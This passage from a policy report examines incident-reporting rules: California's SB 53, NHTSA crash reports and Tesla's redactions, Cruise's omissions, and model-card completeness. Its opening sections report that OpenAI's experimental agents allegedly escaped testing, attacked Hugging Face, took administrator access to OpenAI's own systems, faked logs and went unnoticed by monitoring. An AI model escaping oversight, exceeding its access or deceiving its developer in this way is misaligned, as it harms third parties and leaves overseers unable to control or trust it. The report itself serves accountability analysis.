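The public cannot read these reports. Lawmakers exempted them from public-records requests because, they said, releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information anonymised and aggregated.

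So few companies develop frontier models that it will be hard to make this summary both anonymous and useful. One line about a developer whose agents attacked a model-hosting company would identify everyone involved. The summary can also cover only incidents that were reported to the office, so an empty one would be little evidence that none occurred. Although a developer has to explain why a reported incident qualifies, nobody has to record why an incident was left unreported. This is another case of null compliance. Legislators could question the state about Hugging Face only because the attack was already public.

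### How lawmakers raised the threshold

An earlier version of the bill would probably have required a report. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, records that version's much wider definition of a reportable incident.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
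| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

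The draft set no minimum for the damage caused by a loss of control, so the cost of the Hugging Face break-in might have been enough to make it reportable. The faked logs could also have been reportable without any argument about catastrophic risk. Only the casualty threshold became easier to meet after the draft, falling from 100 people to 50.

In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One change limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, and made developers' assessments of internal use confidential. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the narrowed bill,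 while Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The bill's promoters described it more broadly than its final text supports. A summary on the California State Senate website, from the office of the bill's author, Scott Wiener, lists "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents. A reader of that summary would have expected the Hugging Face attack to qualify.

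This history suggests that lawmakers set the threshold too high, and there is little sign that OpenAI gamed it. A company might game such a rule by presenting ordinary use of a model as an evaluation or by playing down an injury, but OpenAI did not need to do either because state officials agreed that it owed them no report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

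Lobbying clearly influenced the result, but it happened openly, before the rule existed. The clause on deception is more open to gaming in future because the developer is the first to judge whether an episode shows "materially increased" risk.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend updates. The requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so any change to that definition depends on legislators taking it up themselves.

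Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. But in July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong.

### California's complaint against OpenAI

California then sought through an investigation what it had not obtained under the reporting rule. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry in September 2026 and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a parallel demand from a coalition of 15 states. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He blamed the attack on poor security practices at the company, Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

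The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. In response to his subpoenas, it allegedly supplied some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

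The figure of 80 is the plaintiff's account of what OpenAI said, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not explain what counted as a loss of control or over what period the incidents occurred. An agent that opened one forbidden web page and a swarm that attacked another company might each count once. The redactions may have an innocent purpose, since messages about a break-in can reveal the victim's weaknesses. But if Bonta's description is accurate, even an investigator with a subpoena could not tell the trivial incidents from the serious ones.

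Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, the company broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint adds that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

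The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53, and the opening paragraphs don't mention the act either. The unfair-competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so the caption does not by itself rule out an argument based on SB 53. But a claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would be in tension with Snow's testimony. The older laws also let Bonta seek court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models, as this suit does, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

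In a July blog post published before the suit and quoted by KQED, OpenAI said the attack pointed to a need to strengthen its models' alignment, its protections during evaluations and its monitoring of internal tests. OpenAI thereby conceded a weakness in its monitoring, but not that it knew its safeguards were inadequate or misled anyone about them. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack.

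OpenAI also limited what it disclosed voluntarily. Mission Local reports that the company restricted investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. This selective disclosure did not breach SB 53's incident rule if no report was due, but it weakens the argument that voluntary openness can make up for a high reporting threshold.

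### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, well before the suit, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes the company as the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

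The proposed definition of a serious incident is "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The most important word is "could", because it would cover near misses as well as completed attacks. The definition would not require an injury or a billion-dollar loss, and the Hugging Face attack would easily meet it.

But the definition covers only conduct that threatens third parties. Bonta's complaint alleges that swarms of experimental agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. The proposed wording would not cover such an attack unless it also threatened an outsider's confidential information. This omission matters because agents that can take over their developer's computers may be able to switch off the monitoring that would reveal their next escape.

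Extending the law to models in training would also fix less than it seems to, because SB 53 does not limit critical safety incidents to released models and its reporting form asks about internal use. A model that has not yet reached the act's computing threshold might escape the definition, but KQED reports that the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as a more capable unreleased model. The main obstacle to counting the attack as a reportable incident was the requirement for death, injury or catastrophic damage. A duty to monitor for incidents would not help the state much either unless developers had to report what they found.

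### The European definition

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

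This threshold is far lower than the one in SB 53's catastrophic-risk category. Serious harm to one person is enough, and the property clause has no billion-dollar minimum. But the definition still depends on harm, so the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. A company that contains an intrusion quickly may not have suffered "serious" harm to its property. If the agents took personal data, the clause on fundamental rights might apply, but KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data.

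The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models fits the attack more closely. Its reporting deadlines cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model, and it lists cyberattacks as an example. Because the code names this type of event, nobody has to estimate the damage before deciding whether to report it.

### Trivial reports and near misses

The Office of Emergency Services has a reasonable case for a high threshold. AI agents make small unauthorised moves fairly often, and an agency that received a report of each one could overlook a report that mattered. Developers would also have an incentive to protect themselves by filing a lot of boilerplate. A low threshold could also discourage monitoring. The duty to report begins only when a developer discovers something, so the company that monitored most closely would file the most reports and appear the most dangerous.

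The first worry looks smaller given the numbers in California's complaint. If OpenAI had reported all of its roughly 80 losses of control, officials could have read the short statements in a few days. Reports from several developers with similar records would not swamp an agency either, as long as the form required specific facts.

If developers report only after harm occurs, the state also loses the chance to warn others about a broken safeguard before they repeat the mistake. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. SB 53 did not require them to report those incidents either. The public knows about them because the companies chose to disclose them, and it is unknown how many other companies have kept similar incidents private.

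American aviation handles this trade-off with two channels. Aircraft operators must report accidents to federal investigators, while pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. In AI, however, the people who see a near miss usually work for a single developer with a commercial interest in keeping it quiet, so a purely voluntary channel would probably miss many cases.

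The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage incident information among the design choices California faces as it implements the law. The state could keep the 15-day and 24-hour reports for serious events and collect near misses on a slower schedule. Large developers already send the state confidential summaries of internal-use risks. Legislators could require these summaries to list every escape from a test environment, with the date, the safeguard that failed, how long the developer took to notice and whether the model reached anyone else's systems. The state would then no longer depend on a victim or a blog post to learn of an escape, but the public would still need a published total to judge whether the problem was growing.

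## Redacted crash reports for driver-assistance systems and robotaxis

American regulators of automated cars set a much lower reporting threshold than SB 53 does. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes of cars that were driving themselves or helping a person to drive, and one inflated air bag can be enough to require a report. NHTSA publishes the reports, so outsiders should be able to learn far more from them than from California's confidential ones. But Tesla, which files most of the driver-assistance reports, has kept its account of what happened out of the public versions of nearly all its reports.

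### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA first served the rule, Standing General Order 2021-01, on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA has since amended it three times, most recently with the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June.

The order covers two kinds of technology. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software in customers' cars are both Level 2, despite the second name. An automated driving system does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Robotaxis use these systems and count as automated even when a safety monitor is in the car.

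The reporting definitions leave companies little discretion over which crashes to report. A crash can be reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, so a company can't leave one out because its software handed control back a second before impact. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

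| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
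| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report, but only if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

Earlier versions of the reporting requirements were stricter. In 2021 companies had 24 hours to report a serious crash and, according to the trucking publication FleetOwner, had to update the report within 10 days. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes a later version that gave companies five days if a crash had only set off an air bag or led to a tow. The 2025 amendment extended the five-day deadline to every serious crash and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a tow.

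It also removed some minor robotaxi crashes from the reports. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another vehicle hitting a robotaxi and causing less than $1,000 of damage, which companies no longer have to report. The change spares companies some paperwork, but the robotaxi was often blameless in these crashes, so the remaining reports may make the technology look slightly worse.

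The amendment also saves companies work by no longer requiring a monthly report when they have had no crashes. A company's absence from a month's data is therefore another case of null compliance. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order, which a Trump transition team had reportedly recommended abolishing, but complained that the amendment did little about under-reporting.

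### How a narrative becomes a redaction notice

Most of the report form is short fields for facts such as the vehicle, the place, the speed before the crash and the worst injury. In the narrative field, the company explains in prose what happened. NHTSA has decided that only three fields could contain confidential business information: the driving software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), and the narrative. It considers the rest too similar to what police already release to be confidential.

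To claim confidentiality, a company ticks a box beside each field it wants to protect. The online form hides the whole answer for the software version or the operating conditions. In the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it considers confidential, and the form replaces them in the public copy with a standard redaction notice. The company must also email NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the claim, a signed certificate, and both versions of the report. One letter can cover every report filed at the same time.

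NHTSA tells companies to tailor their confidentiality claims narrowly and warns that requesting confidentiality does not guarantee it. But the form lets a company bracket its entire narrative as confidential. NHTSA still receives the full text, while the public sees only the short fields and a redaction notice.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in the summer of 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents* reported three crashes in July, when the fleet had only about 12 cars, according to the news site. Tesla had redacted the narratives in all three crash reports.

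Tesla continued to redact its crash narratives for months. The journalist Noah Washington, writing for Torque News, counted 18 Tesla filings with the same redaction notice in place of every narrative. Waymo, whose fleet is far larger, had filed 697 reports, with narratives that often exceeded 200 words. NHTSA's form produces a standard notice automatically, so the identical wording matters less than Washington suggests. But Tesla chose to hide every narrative in full, including words that could not have revealed any engineering details.

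Washington also argued that the redactions compromised NHTSA's search for defects. That is doubtful, since the agency had the unredacted reports. The redactions did keep researchers, insurers, journalists and passengers from looking for patterns.

In May 2026 Tesla refiled its older reports without the confidentiality claims. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes each narrative, covering July 2025 to March 2026.

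| What happened | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hit the Tesla while it was stopped | 6 | A city bus sideswiped it at a red light; a truck hit it from behind at a stop sign |
| Another vehicle hit it while it was moving slowly | 2 | An SUV hit it from behind as it crept forward at 2 mph |
| The automated system hit an object or parked vehicle | 5 | A metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck |
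| A remote operator drove it into something | 2 | A metal fence at 8 mph; a construction barricade at 9 mph |
| Other | 2 | A dog ran into it; a car with a punctured tire touched a curb |

Other people seem to have caused about half of the crashes. In one, a pedicab clipped the mirror of a Tesla waiting at a red light. Before the release, Washington had wondered whether the system had failed to detect a cyclist in that crash. Of the three July crashes, which had looked alarming for such a small fleet, two were collisions from behind and one was a remote operator's mistake.

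The remote-operator crashes also show that a report field can mislead when the narrative is missing. Tesla marked the system as "Verified Engaged" in every report, and Washington took this to mean that the software was controlling the car at impact. In two of the crashes, a person was driving remotely after the software had got stuck. The label is accurate under the order's 30-second rule, but it didn't reveal that a person was driving. These crashes raise a different safety question, which is whether remote operators can see and react well enough to take over.

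Tesla wrote these accounts, so readers still have to trust its description of who hit whom, but the accounts are specific enough that a bus company or police department could contradict them.

Washington's count of 18 is probably higher than Electrek's 17 because Washington counted filings, while Electrek counted "unique" incidents. The order allows several reports on one crash as new facts emerge. Washington's tally includes four collisions with SUVs, but the released narratives describe only two. This also suggests repeated filings, although Tesla could have changed how it classified a vehicle.

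The new openness seems to have lasted. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a public narrative from Dallas in September 2026. In it, a robotaxi carrying two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider reported seeking medical care.

It is unclear why Tesla began publishing its robotaxi crash narratives. The unravelling argument is one possible explanation. Once every other robotaxi company had published its narratives, readers had good reason to assume the worst about Tesla. Electrek called the secrecy a "self-inflicted wound", since most of the hidden facts were harmless to Tesla. But the same pressure has not led Tesla to publish the narratives in its driver-assistance reports.

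### The fatal crashes behind the redactions

Tesla still redacts 99.9% of the narratives in its driver-assistance crash reports, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated on 15 October 2026. It says Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla also hides the software version and whether the car was inside its approved operating conditions.

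In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 Tesla crash reports for July 2026, the most for any month so far. Four of the crashes were fatal, and Tesla had redacted the same three fields in those four reports.

Electrek has tried to identify the crashes in such reports by matching them to local news stories. The public fields give the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed and time. Its reporters convert the time from UTC to local time, compare it with the time police gave, and check that the vehicle and the death also match. They then confirm that no other crash that month fits. By mid-October their list had nine fatal crashes that police and local media had described without mentioning driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November.

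Some of the matches add important facts. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Tesla that had stopped in a live motorway lane, killing the Tesla's driver, and troopers could not explain why the car was there. Tesla's report shows that driver assistance was engaged and the car was at 0 mph. Electrek found a very similar death in Mesa, Arizona, weeks later. The two cars could have stopped because of a shared defect or because both drivers fell ill, and the redacted narratives might show which. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is also sealed.

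A car in Clute, Texas, left the road and landed in a park pool. Police suspected a medical episode. Tesla's filing gives a speed of 104 mph, which had not appeared in the public record. Electrek had also reported that a death in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the federal data, and the crash appeared in NHTSA's next release.

A match shows that the system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but not that it caused the crash. The order also counts an attempt to switch the system on that the car rejected. Nor can the matches establish which Tesla product was running. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, describes the death of a passenger in Batavia, Illinois, but Tesla reported only that driver assistance was engaged, and Electrek inferred that it was Full Self-Driving because the car was turning left. Tesla could confirm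 or correct this reasonable inference by releasing one field.

Electrek, which is openly hostile to the redactions, notes that after a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, Tesla disclosed that the driver had overridden the system. If Tesla releases such details only when they show its software was not at fault, it is disclosing selectively.

### Tesla's argument for secrecy and the court's answer

The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 under the Freedom of Information Act to get the hidden data. Tesla joined the case to oppose release. The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* quotes Tesla's argument that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, causing financial harm.

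Tesla's argument has some merit, because a rival with thousands of narratives, each labelled with a software version, could study which updates fixed which problems. But a safety regulator's data should also make it possible to assess whether a system works. The argument would be stronger if Tesla had asked to hide only the version numbers, or only the sentences describing how the software reached a decision.

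On 25 March 2026, the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled mostly in Tesla's favour on the most important fields (FOIA Advisor, *Court opinions*, 2026). It held that NHTSA could lawfully withhold Tesla's narratives and software versions. But NHTSA had not justified withholding the operating-conditions field, because the parties still disputed whether release would cause foreseeable harm, and it had wrongly redacted information from other manufacturers. The judge wanted more evidence before deciding whether privacy justified hiding exact crash locations, and described the privacy interest as barely more than trivial.

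Under the court's reasoning, a company that consistently keeps information secret has a stronger claim to confidentiality. The law required the court to consider how Tesla customarily treats the information, not how the industry does. Tesla had always withheld its narratives, so it did not matter that other companies publish theirs. The judge also gave weight to the fact that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, which led the company to rely on confidentiality. Edelman and colleagues found something similar in employment law, where judges came to accept employers' own version of compliance.

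Tesla's confidentiality requests to NHTSA have become boilerplate too. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a November letter about late crash reports, Tesla warned that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. It repeated that sentence and most of the rest of the letter in December, in a separate investigation. Both letters cite NHTSA's long history of treating such material as confidential.

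The ruling allows secrecy but does not require it. Tesla released its robotaxi narratives about two months after winning the right to withhold its narratives. The released narratives are a few sentences each and reveal little engineering, which makes it harder to argue that a plain account of a crash is a trade secret. NHTSA could also refuse blanket confidentiality claims in future, or add a public field for a short description of events. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the agency, testified to Congress in 2023 that the redactions seemed to go beyond genuine business secrets and covered information essential to judging the systems, according to Washington.

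### Late reports and an unfinished audit

Unlike redaction, late filing delays the regulator's access to crash information. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, its standard process for checking compliance, into Tesla's reporting. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the audit, says Tesla filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. In most cases, it was required to report within one or five days of learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

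NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 25 September, contains the agency's first list of questions for Tesla. The agency said it had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that might be missing from the federal data. It told Tesla to list every such crash since August 2021.

The agency dropped that demand two weeks later in a revised letter, which also moved the deadline from 6 to 21 November. NHTSA instead asked Tesla to explain how it handles complaints and lawsuits, including those its own vehicle data do not support. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching older data for reportable crashes, and why the company had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA had read about in a newspaper. Some of the new questions were more direct, but a list of missing crashes would have been easier to check against complaints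 and court records than Tesla's description of its process.

Tesla sent an initial response on the new deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity". The public therefore can't see much of Tesla's explanation for its reports, which were also redacted. In October 2026, 14 months after the audit began, Electrek described Tesla as still under investigation over its reporting and mentioned no penalty. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

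Faulty data collection may be the true explanation, but it would still be a serious problem because defect investigators depend on these reports. In a separate investigation of how FSD performs in glare and poor visibility, NHTSA said that a data limitation could have led to under-reporting of relevant crashes. Tesla did not report one fatal crash from November 2023 until June 2024. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) shows that NHTSA still had enough information to upgrade that investigation in 2026, and that it asked Tesla for data on eight crashes reported under the order.

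### What Cruise left out

An incomplete published narrative can do more harm than a redacted one. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. Staff had also played video of the crash in meetings with officials, but a poor internet connection interrupted some showings, and staff did not point out what happened after the first impact. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

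California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The state's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, later settled with the company for $112,500. In 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

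The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size, and losing its permits hurt it far more. Tesla's redactions are lawful and readers can see that something is missing, whereas Cruise's account gave readers no reason to look for a second event. Regulators discovered the omission by checking the account against video, but NHTSA's order does not require companies to attach video to their reports.

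### California's disengagement reports

As another measure of safety, California's DMV for years required companies testing automated cars on public roads to publish annual counts of disengagements, in which the automated mode stops and a person takes over. The rule covered cases where the technology failed or where the test driver had to take control immediately for safety.

Companies had to decide which driver interventions were "required" for safety, and Google's first report, for 2014 and 2015, shows how much judgement this involved. Google trained its drivers to take over whenever they had doubts, then replayed their interventions in a simulator to see what the car would have done. It reported 69 cases in which the driver had needed to act for safety, and in 13 of them the simulated car hit something. The method was thoughtful, but another company could have used a different simulator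 or a looser standard and reported a very different number from the same drives.

Disengagement counts also gave companies a bad incentive, because a company looked safer if its drivers hesitated to intervene or if it tested on empty suburban roads. Journalists still ranked companies by miles per disengagement, and Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, eventually criticised the measure as a poor guide to safety. Tesla could avoid reporting disengagements in its customers' cars by classifying FSD as driver assistance, which exempted millions of miles from the rule.

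NHTSA's crash reports are better evidence than disengagement reports because companies have much less room for judgement about whether an air bag inflated or someone left in an ambulance. But crash reports don't capture near misses, which disengagement reports were meant to reveal. Waymo is open about its crashes to a degree, but it went to court to stop the DMV from releasing some of its safety information (Hawkins, *Waymo wins bid to keep some of its robotaxi safety details secret*).

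### Why crash counts mislead

The order requires companies to report crashes but not how far their systems drove, so even complete and timely narratives would not show which system is safest. Waymo's 697 reports and Tesla's 18 mostly reflect how much each company was driving. Tesla's large share of driver-assistance reports has the same problem, as Electrek acknowledges, because its customers probably drive more miles with such systems than any other company's customers do.

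Dividing crash counts by miles driven helps only if companies are equally good at learning of their crashes. Tesla's cars send data back to the company, so it can learn of a crash that nobody complained about. A manufacturer whose cars don't send data may have to wait for a customer, a lawyer or a journalist to report the crash.

| | Connected carmaker | Unconnected carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with driver assistance on | 100 million | 10 million |
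| Actual reportable crashes | 100 | 20 |
| Share the company learns of | 95% | 25% |
| Crashes it reports | 95 | 5 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |

The connected carmaker's system crashes half as often, but it looks 19 times worse by raw count. It still looks almost twice as bad after adjusting for miles, because the company monitors its cars best.

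Crash rates can be compared fairly only if the miles were driven in similar conditions. Drivers use assistance heavily on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in cities, so a low rate may be due to the roads rather than the software. A human driver may also take over just before the most difficult moments.

NHTSA itself made a mistake with this kind of comparison when it said that crash rates for Tesla cars had fallen after the company installed Autosteer, its lane-keeping feature. The statistician Randy Whitfield asked for the underlying data, and the agency refused to release it until a federal judge rejected its reasons in 2018. Salon (2019) reports that Whitfield found NHTSA had used only a limited part of the data, and that the fuller set pointed to a higher crash rate after Autosteer. Outsiders could not have challenged the agency's reassuring figure without these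 records.

NHTSA could fix part of this by requiring each company to report monthly mileage for each system, by road type. Its crash form already asks how the company learned of each crash. With both, a reader could at least see when a low crash rate came from a company that rarely hears about its crashes.

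## Model cards and the completeness of AI documentation

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, drawing on nutrition labels for food and datasheets for electronic parts. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), a card was meant to state a model's intended use, its known limitations and how well it performs for different groups of people, so that others could decide whether to adopt it. A card is hard to make complete because people may use the model in ways its developer never tried.

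Developers of the most capable models later expanded the model card into the system card, which also covers the risks of deploying the model. A system card can run to more than a hundred pages and may now include the risk summaries that SB 53 requires.

Studies of model cards often report one score for "completeness" or "transparency", which can mix four qualities: whether a card exists, whether its sections are filled in, whether the content is specific to the model, and whether it is true. For example, a company that releases a model for finding tumours in medical scans may publish no card, or publish one with an empty limitations section. It may fill that section with "this model can make mistakes", which is true of every model. Or it may write that the model misses 12% of tumours in patients under 40, which is specific but could be false.

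A program can check whether a model card exists and whether its sections contain text. Judging whether the text is specific requires a person to read it, and verifying it requires testing the model or seeing the developer's records. Most of the large studies therefore measure whether cards exist and have their sections filled in.

### What 32,111 model cards contained

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. The 32,111 models with cards, about 43% of the total, accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

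| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they built a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Popular models had fuller cards, but some of the extra text was boilerplate. Among the top 100 models, 89% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production", compared with 12% across all cards. These sections also discussed actual flaws in the data or the model more often than the average card did.

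About 85% of the environmental sections matched a template that model-building software had inserted automatically. That software can also track a training run's carbon emissions, so a stock sentence may still include a figure specific to one model.

The researchers also tested whether better cards affect use. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team measured downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added and compared them with downloads of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while those in the comparison group did not change significantly. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group.

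Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation is weak, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. The experiment gives some reason to think a good card attracts users, but it can't show whether those users chose models more wisely.

Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found them on 67% of the models on Hugging Face. The median card had 238 words, and lengths ranged from 11 characters to more than 18 million. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looked at 100 varied cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them. Most of the difference from the earlier 15% probably comes from the choice of cards and from what each study counted as evaluation.

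The pattern of gaps has changed less. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) found that model cards covered technical details well but covered governance matters, such as incident reporting, poorly. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) again found that more popular models had more complete cards. But text-generation models, the largest category, tended to have less complete cards than others.

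### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to score large developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can be built on. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. For example, a company earns a point if it discloses how much computing it used in the final training run. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then correct or add to its disclosures, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

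The average final score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, earning 15% of the available points for its size, make-up and accessibility. They earned 69% for release practices, partly because every company publishes its terms of use and a change log.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, but the 2025 score is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers had changed most of the indicators. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new and 9 were unchanged, and some of the revised ones were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for.

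The set of companies also changed, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored below average. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had submitted their own reports, but in 2025 the researchers had to write six of the 13 reports from public information. Scores for eight of the companies assessed in both years show how much this matters.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who first wrote the 2025 report |
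|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |

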